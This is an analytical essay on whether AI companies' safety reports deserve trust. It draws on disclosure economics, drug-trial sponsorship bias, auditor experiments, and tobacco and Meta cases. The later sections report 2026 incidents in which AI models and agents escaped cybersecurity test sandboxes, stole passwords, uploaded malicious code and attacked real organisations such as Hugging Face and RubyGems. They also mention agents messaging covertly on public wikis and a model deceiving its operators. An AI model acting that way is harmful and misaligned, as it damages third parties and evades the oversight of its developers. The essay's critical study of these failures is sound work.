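### Is alarm really against a company's interest?

Bad news from a company deserves extra weight only if the company has something to lose by reporting it. Many critics think that AI companies gain from frightening people. Alexander describes and rejects three versions of this suspicion. A warning may advertise the product, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. It may draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. Or it may persuade governments to trust only a few large companies with the technology and ban everyone else.

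The timing of the companies' warnings has encouraged the suspicion. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported in June that both companies were sharpening their warnings as they headed for the stock market, and that critics called this "fear-mongering" or an attempt to win over investors. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction distracts from dangers that already exist, including military AI systems that help to kill people.

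The companies could also gain from some of the rules they favour. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) says the two companies recommend similar federal regulation. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, compete with the products both companies sell. They also let outsiders do safety research without a developer's permission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". A rule against open models might reduce a real danger, but it could also leave the public more dependent on the companies' own findings.

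Alexander replies that experts with no stake in these companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

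The survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell products. It is weaker evidence about how they use that fear now, because someone can sincerely believe a warning and also choose a profitable moment to repeat it. The survey also covered AI in general, so it can't confirm what a company reports about its own latest model.

The suspicion is much more plausible for some kinds of bad news than for others. When OpenAI announced that Astra could break into well-protected systems, it disclosed a danger and also told customers how capable the model was. Admitting that a model deceived its operators, or that the company's security failed, is much less useful as advertising. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is similarly poor advertising. So is a remark in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) by Dean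 Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who acknowledged that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents and called this "the big issue".

In the numerical example, a team that gained from alarm might correctly flag 90% of the dangerous models but also call 30% of the safe ones dangerous. After a warning from that team, the chance that a model is dangerous would be about 43%, compared with 90.9% after a warning from the team slanted towards reassurance. Readers should therefore ask how much a piece of bad news harmed the company before giving it extra weight.

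### What does silence tell outsiders?

Selective disclosure means misleading people by publishing some true findings and withholding others. Two economists argued in 1981 that this should fail when the audience is suspicious enough.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so does best by stating the true number.

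Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld data are very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

Readers of AI safety results often don't know how many tests a developer ran. If they knew that it had published eight out of ten, they would assume the worst about the other two, and the public would hardly need to worry about selective disclosure. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. They therefore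 treat silence as only moderately bad, so managers with poor results can stay silent and be judged the same as managers who have none.

For example, suppose that a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and that half of all developers have no result because they never ran the test or it didn't work. Outsiders assume that a silent developer would score the average for all silent developers, which is about 41. A developer that scored 60 will publish, because silence would make it look worse. One that scored 20 will say nothing, and outsiders will treat it as if it had scored 41. If 90% of developers had a result and outsiders knew this, the average would fall to about 24, and developers would gain less by hiding low scores. If everyone had a result, it would fall to zero and the apple seller's logic would apply again.

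AI safety testing is closer to Dye's case than to the box of apples, because outsiders rarely know which tests a team ran. A developer could move closer to the apple seller's position by publishing its planned tests in advance, because readers would then notice a missing result. Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction in its risk reports partly helps readers notice what is missing.

Developers also design many of their own tests. In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, Shishkin (2022) modelled someone who designs a test to get a project approved and can pretend afterwards that the test produced no evidence. When tests often fail to produce evidence, the designer does best with a pass-or-fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above a threshold. Many of the thresholds in safety frameworks are pass-or-fail. Companies may have chosen this format only because it is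 easy to act on, but it gives readers less information than a score would.

Real audiences also seem less suspicious than the theory requires. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Receivers underestimated how unfavourable the withheld information was, so withholding it could benefit the sender.

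Silence can even be reassuring. *No news is good news* presents a model in which managers fear that investors will sue them for hiding bad news. Investors therefore expect managers to disclose it, and take silence as a sign that all is well. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, this could apply to some safety findings, but only those that investors could plausibly sue over, which probably excludes a worrying result about a danger ten years away.

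### Cheap talk and costly signals

Someone selling apples can't get away with lying about how many there are, because buyers will count them. Much of what companies say about safety can't be checked this way. Grossman mentions a doctor who tells a patient, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". The patient can't verify this, and the worst doctor could say it just as easily. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A company's assurance that it takes safety seriously is cheap talk, even when it is true.

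Alex Bores, the New York legislator, suggests comparing what companies say with what their lobbyists do. He wrote on X that technology companies had a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Yet OpenAI representatives told reporters in September that if the government would not regulate AI companies, they needed independent auditors. These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants to choose its own auditors, but then its support for auditing commits it to much less than it first appears to.

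A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating. Milgrom cites Michael Spence's 1973 account of education, in which talented workers study longer to show employers their talent, which works because studying is easier for them than for others. The size of a company's sacrifice matters less than whether a company that didn't care about safety would have made it too.

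OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 is a weak signal by this standard, because after the Hugging Face incident even a company interested only in profit would have wanted to repair its defences before the agents did something worse. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department may be a stronger one. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic insisted on limits on military use. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. A company that wanted only revenue would probably have accepted the government's terms, although Anthropic may have won some goodwill from recruits and customers by refusing.

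But a costly signal is evidence only of the quality someone needs in order to send it. Anthropic's refusal suggests that its leaders will give up money for a principle. It doesn't show that the company's tests for deception are well designed or that its risk reports are complete.

Grossman's solution for products whose quality is hard to verify is a warranty. A buyer can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car but can tell when it breaks down, so a maker of bad cars will lose money by promising free repairs. An AI developer could make a similar promise by accepting liability for specified harms. This would work best for ordinary accidents, because no company could pay for a catastrophe, and a company that expected to go bankrupt anyway would lose nothing by offering the warranty.

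### Does safety work survive only where it is convenient?

The bleakest view of safety work at these companies is that leaders support it only when it doesn't interfere with their other goals. On this view, the researchers can be entirely sincere. Their employer pays them well, publishes their papers and adopts the rules they propose, as long as none of this hinders the company much. When a rule threatens the company's competitive position, leaders drop it and give a responsible-sounding reason, and the staff who can't accept the reason leave. If this view is right, we would expect safety teams to produce many true and useful findings but companies to postpone very few launches.

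This view explains a good deal, but its supporters can dismiss almost any evidence against it by saying that a sacrifice was good publicity, or that it must have been small because the company survived it. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department and its six-week training delay both count against the view to some extent. Anyone who disagrees should say in advance how large a sacrifice would count against it.

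The best defence of the companies is that safety teams can do good work even though they rarely win a direct dispute over a launch date. Losing time hurts a company in a race most, so a safety team that uses 5% of the company's computing power is much less of an obstacle than one that makes everything take 5% longer. Much of the important research, including the effort to understand what happens inside a model, needs people and computers more than it needs delay. A researcher can also disagree with the company's strategy, say so in public as Hubinger did, and still report results accurately.

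Leaders who want speed have their own reasons to want accurate results. If a safety team wrongly tells them that a model can't escape its test environment, the company may not learn of the mistake until the model breaks into someone else's computers. Even a leader who cares only about winning would want to know about such a danger beforehand, but would have much less reason to tell the public.

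## What do other industries show about research paid for by an interested party?

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how results differ when an interested party pays for the research. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and others pay for the rest. Most published trial reports list the funder, so researchers can compare how often each kind of trial favours the drug.

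### Drug and device trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by the manufacturer with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that the product worked, we would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies to do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

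Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the sponsored studies were of lower quality. They found no difference in how the studies assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Checking each study against the standard list of flaws would therefore not have explained the gap. The same could be true of a system card whose tests all look competent.

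A sponsor can influence a study in ways that such a checklist misses. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several that Lundh and colleagues mention, including framing the question and describing the results favourably. The review found some evidence of favourable description, because conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

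Another, innocent explanation is that companies may also mostly pay to test drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. One pair was the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* reports that Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding.

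In a draft paper, Oostrom estimated that a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. The trials' observable features did not explain the difference, but publication bias contributed to it, because trials with disappointing results were less likely to be published. Doctors could therefore overestimate a drug's effectiveness even if every published trial were sound.

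Even a modest excess of good news, such as a ratio of 1.27, can hide many missed dangers. In the invented example of two safety teams, the slanted team called only 1.17 times as many models safe as the impartial team, yet it approved six times as many dangerous ones. Most of the models were safe, so most of both teams' "safe" verdicts were correct.

There is good evidence that sponsors' medical trials overstate benefits, but very little on whether they understate harms, which matter most for AI safety. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers that compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. The combined ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the bias could go in either direction.

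### Auditors

An auditor's job is closer to a safety team's, because both are supposed to find problems the company might prefer not to have. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

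Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. When asked what the correct figures would be, the auditors leaned the same way, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Still, it is striking that a few words on a page had any effect, since no client was waiting for the answer and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, so they had good reason to be careful.

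To find out what causes the bias, Moore and colleagues put 112 other people in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients on what a company was worth. They then gave the experimenter a private estimate and earned extra money if it was close to the $14 million a panel of experts had chosen. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Since a more accurate estimate could have earned them more, they probably believed their own estimates.

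The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. How the agents were paid made no significant difference, and those on a fixed fee also favoured their clients. In a further experiment, so did agents who never met their clients. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have looked at a question from one side remember that side's arguments more easily, and can't simply disregard them when asked for an impartial answer.

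If safety researchers are like these agents, a company could stop giving them shares and still get biased judgements, because the researchers would still see the launch from the company's side. But the payments in the experiment were only a few dollars, so we can't conclude that shares worth millions would have no effect. The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay.

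### Telling people about the conflict

A common remedy is to disclose who stands to gain from the advice and let the audience make allowances. This differs from the apple seller's disclosure, which covered all the evidence. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosing the conflict works.

They asked students to guess how much money was in jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Others, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. In one condition the advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two they earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and the researchers told the estimators about this in only one of them. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain gives the full results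 in a doctoral thesis of the same name:

| Average per jar | Interests aligned | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their guesses became less accurate.

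*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect the audience to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and in a related study people judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. The audience starts from the adviser's number and doesn't move far enough away from it.

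One weakness of the coin experiment was that students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The researchers therefore ran another version with house prices, which participants could judge better. The average suggested price was about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed, although none of the houses had sold for much more than $200,000.

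Sah later repeated the house-price experiment and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. The people receiving the advice did not do noticeably worse on most measures in the repeat, but the combined results of the two experiments showed that disclosure lost them money. Sah had found in other experiments that disclosure sometimes makes advisers more careful. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of the encouraging experiments are unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Unconscious bias in a safety researcher would be much harder to spot.

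Disclosure seems to work better alongside a second opinion. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to an adviser with a conflict of interest when they also heard from one without a conflict, but only if they received both opinions together, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that this adviser's suggestion was clearly biased. This is a reason to publish an outside assessment of a model at the same time as the company's own.

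### Tobacco and Meta

The experiments studied people who misjudged the evidence. But a company's staff can also judge a danger correctly and then see the company conceal it or carry on anyway.

American tobacco companies are the best-known example. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts how the companies privately accepted in the 1950s that studies linking smoking to lung cancer were right. In 1954 they placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate closely with people who protected public health. They also set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for independent research. By its own account, the council had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers by 1986.

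These figures were accurate, and much of the research was good. But most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred research that might point to another cause of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The public learned the purpose of the funding only when lawsuits forced the companies to release their documents in the 1990s.

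The tobacco companies found the danger but failed to publish it or act on it. They also influenced which questions other scientists studied, and checking the 2,600 papers for errors would not have revealed this. A frontier developer could do something similar without dishonest intent, by funding a lot of interesting safety research that doesn't address whether it should release its next model.

Meta, which owns Instagram, is a more recent case. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in which staff reported that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure described girls who already had such problems, and that the research did not measure what Instagram caused.

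On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged young users' mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, Newsday (2026) reported. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. New Mexico's attorney general said that executives had disregarded internal warnings, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026), though he was describing a case he had just won. A judge later added $567 million and ordered measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

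The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

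If the New Mexico jury was right, Meta also failed to publish or use its researchers' findings. The researchers had studied the harm and reported it to their colleagues. The penalties probably came too late and were too small to have changed the company's decisions. Fortune (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the two New Mexico sums together equal less than two days of it.

Cases like Meta's may also discourage companies from looking for harm, because a company that never studies its users has fewer embarrassing documents for a court to read. A frontier developer has a similar reason to avoid writing down its concerns about a model. But we know about the tobacco and Meta cases because they ended in court. A company that found a danger and quietly fixed it would attract much less attention, so we can't infer from these cases how often companies ignore their own researchers.

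### Technology money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla think large technology companies now fund universities in a similar way to the tobacco industry, which secretly tried to recruit sympathetic scientists through Project Whitecoat. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company, a category that included OpenAI. Among professors who had written about AI ethics, 19 of 33 had received such money. Counting past jobs at these companies and support from them during graduate study raised the number to 32.

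This matters if universities are expected to check the companies' safety claims. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that critics often need a company's permission to study its systems, so they may have to accept a conflict of interest to do the work. Their paper also cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

The comparison has limits, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge most of them. They can't show that technology companies intend to distort research, because no lawsuit has produced documents like those from the tobacco companies. The four universities are unusually prestigious, and the funding of many professors was unknown. Abdalla and Abdalla also say they chose tobacco partly because readers already dislike it and would therefore think more critically about technology money. That dislike may make the comparison more persuasive, but it doesn't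 make the two industries more alike.

The biggest gap in Abdalla and Abdalla's work is that they counted financial ties without measuring how those ties affected the research. They had no equivalent to Lundh and colleagues' comparison of results from sponsored and independent trials. The closest evidence is Hagendorff and Meding's finding that industry papers on machine learning did not lag behind academic ones in considering social impact. This is mildly reassuring, though a paper can discuss social impact without reporting anything its sponsor would dislike.

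### How well do these comparisons fit AI?

Drug companies have less freedom than AI developers in how they test their products. A drug trial normally follows a protocol that the researchers fixed in advance, and a regulator examines the results before the company can sell the drug. AI safety teams choose many of their own tests and can change them as they go. If sponsorship affects drug trials despite these controls, it could affect AI safety research more.

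Published protocols alone don't seem to remove the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a full protocol available and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Only five of the 409 made their data available. Highly cited trials are often successes, so these percentages are probably higher than for trials in general.

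AI testers can also choose how hard to try, which drug researchers mostly cannot. To learn whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to give it good tools, clear instructions and enough attempts. If they stop early, the model will look weaker and safer than it is, and outsiders may not be able to tell. An honest team might still stop early because it is tired and the launch date is close.

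Other differences favour the AI companies. Smoking mostly killed customers decades later, so tobacco companies had less reason to listen to their scientists than an AI developer has when its researchers warn that a model might soon break out of a test.

AI safety researchers also often say they took the job because they think AI is dangerous, whereas people who test a new antidepressant rarely start out afraid of it. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that bias comes mainly from whose side people feel they are on. If so, a researcher who identifies with others worried about AI might lean towards alarm rather than reassurance.

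However, many of these researchers believe the world is safer if their employer stays ahead of less careful rivals. To them, a test result that delays a launch seems bad for both the company and safety. A tobacco scientist who hid a finding had to choose between the company and the public, but a safety researcher who thinks the two have the same interests may not notice any conflict between them.

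## Which safety research do AI companies carry out, publish or hold back?

A company chooses which questions its safety team studies and which results it publishes. Outsiders can learn something about what the team studies by counting its papers, but they know much less about what the company doesn't publish.

### What the companies study

The 2024 review by Delaney and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows where three leading companies started. Delaney's team collected papers from the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from a preprint server, and counted a paper from the server only if its first author worked at one of the companies. They sorted the 80 papers into 11 research areas, placing each in the area it fit best.

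| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies) | 1 |
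| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected. They thought this work would do little for companies' reputations, regulatory compliance or products. The lack of research on multi-agent safety looks more serious now that a swarm of OpenAI's agents has carried out attacks nobody asked for. They did not list control as a lasting gap, and monitoring models has since become a major expense, at least at OpenAI. A company can evidently take up a neglected area quickly once it has a practical need.

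The number of papers a company publishes on a subject is only a rough guide to how much work it does on it, because some subjects are easier to publish than others. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability papers cause few problems, whereas a paper on defeating safeguards could help attackers. A company could therefore do as much work on robustness as on interpretability but publish half as many papers.

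*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety that included harm after a product's release. It identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more than that of any of the six universities.

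The companies paid less attention to what happens when people use their products. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' work on generative AI, and 217 university papers, or 6%. Universities produced 53 papers on misinformation, compared with eight from the companies. Only six company papers dealt with how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot.

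Accuracy was an exception. The companies published 24 papers on problems such as invented facts and coding errors, and the universities published 28, but relative to total output the companies published about twice as much. Customers soon notice when a model invents an answer, so here a company's commercial interest largely coincides with the public's.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a belief that the worst dangers lie in the future and come from the model itself. Either would lead a company to study models in the laboratory, so the counts can't show which matters more. The difference between 4% and 6% is also small, and the study left out system cards.

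Researchers outside AI companies favor similar topics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from across the field and found that 72% were about interpretability, training for alignment, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). About 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from systems already in use. Universities have the same gap, so profit can't fully explain it. But companies hold most of the records of how people use their models, so many academics couldn't fill the gap even if they wanted to.

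Critics also disagree about what the companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues think the companies give too much attention to speculative future dangers. The experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) think the companies are badly unprepared for those dangers, and gave none of them better than a D+ in this area. Some of these experts questioned the companies' reliance on interpretability and on reading a model's written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

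*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to a shared view, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from frontier developers, governments, universities and civil society. They said research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and urged companies and countries to agree on sharing information. By that standard, a company needs a good reason to withhold safety research.

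### Company reports and outside tests

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data. A score of 0 meant no reported evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail for readers to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

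The method probably exaggerates this gap. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so they would have missed any study that ignored the subject, while a developer's report that ignored it scored zero. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not how good its tests are.

The decline in developers' own reporting is harder to explain away. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta published detailed bias results for its early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest one, and Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they can't measure the electricity used to train it or find out what the company paid its data workers.

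Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". A third reason for limited reporting was that developers often lacked good methods or enough staff, especially for subjects such as privacy and labour.

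These findings concern social harms. Reuel and colleagues excluded tests for dangers such as biological weapons, which take up much of a safety team's time. Companies may be more forthcoming about those tests. Some of the researchers had worked on models in the study, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

### Evidence that companies withhold research

The best-known accusation of holding back research concerns OpenAI's economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left the company in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Gizmodo adds that Cunningham had moved to METR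 and that OpenAI had reportedly become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as those on how many jobs AI might replace.

Both articles rely on the same WIRED report and its unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. The report is fairly good evidence of a dispute over publication, because it includes a named researcher's words to colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about safety research, because a forecast of job losses has immediate political consequences and a company might handle it more cautiously than a paper on interpretability.

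Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told them that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival products. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which fits this account. But publications fell more generally in that period, and Google DeepMind was turning from a research laboratory into the developer of a major product.

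Other employees describe a less deliberate withholding of safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Two Anthropic researchers told an outside researcher privately that staff were generally free to publish safety work, but that some of it went unpublished and teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both were anonymous and still worked for Anthropic, so their account deserves no more weight than those of unnamed critics.

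Lack of time probably explains most unpublished work, since many results are too small to be worth weeks of writing. But busy researchers would leave out good and bad news alike, so this can't easily explain why a company stops reporting on a subject soon after it becomes embarrassing.

Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a company may keep it from rivals. The company might sincerely believe that secrecy prevents a dangerous race, but secrecy also protects its profits and leaves other companies' models less safe than they could be.

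The risk that information will be misused is a stronger reason for secrecy, but it applies to less of the research. A company shouldn't publish instructions for defeating its safeguards, but it can usually disclose that a weakness exists. For example, OpenAI disclosed Astra's hacking abilities without listing the flaws Astra could exploit.

The clearest evidence that companies withhold information to protect their reputations is the decline in environmental reporting. Developers had published environmental figures before, so they knew how to, and the figures would not help an attacker. Competition may have contributed, because rivals can use energy figures to estimate how much computing power went into a model, but one interviewee named reputation as the reason. There is much less evidence that companies hide bad findings about dangerous capabilities or deception, and most of it is general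 complaints from former staff.

### When companies published bad news about themselves

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Four of them had used the same contractor, Irregular, to run cybersecurity tests. The tests should have been sealed off from the internet, but some were connected to it by mistake, and the models attacked real targets. The four companies' disclosures are unusually easy to compare because their problems were so similar. Most of the dates below come from a log of these and related incidents kept by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

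| Company | Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face posted first, on July 16. OpenAI followed on July 21 |
| Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during Irregular's tests | Anthropic announced it on July 30 |
| OpenAI | A model attacked a real website during an Irregular test | OpenAI described it in a post in early August |
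| Meta | A model broke into another company during an Irregular test | The Information reported it, and Meta confirmed it on August 5 |
| Anthropic | A fourth break-in, from January | Anthropic announced it on September 9 |
| OpenAI | Agents exchanged messages on public wikis and, in May, attacked the software repository RubyGems | Outside researchers published two reports by mid-September |
| Google | A model broke into three companies in May during an Irregular test | Google confirmed it on September 18 after the Wall Street Journal asked |

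Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the best example of a voluntary disclosure. The company began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It checked 141,006 test runs, found the three incidents, and published them within a week of starting. In one, a model stole passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything.

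Outside events partly prompted even this disclosure. Anthropic checked for break-ins only after a rival's incident had shown what to look for, though the earliest of the three dated from April. By July 27 the company had also notified Irregular and the affected organisations, so the news might have leaked anyway.

Google had a similar problem with the same contractor. It learned of the hacks at the end of July but said nothing until it confirmed them about seven weeks later, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google explained that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it realised that the target was real. If so, its incidents were milder than Anthropic's worst one. But Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI developers not to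 disclose a security lapse. During those seven weeks, anyone who took its silence to mean that it had had no lapses would have thought its testing was safer than it was.

Google's rule also has a practical cost. If companies disclose only the incidents that cause harm, other developers can't learn from the near misses.

Meta confirmed its incident only after journalists had found out about it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating and would publish a "full retrospective". Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw.

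OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It volunteered the Irregular incident, although Anthropic had already drawn attention to the contractor. Outsiders were the first to reveal its agents' activity on Hugging Face, the wikis and RubyGems. OpenAI may have kept that activity secret, or its monitoring may have been too weak to notice it. Either way, the public could not rely on OpenAI alone to learn what its agents had done.

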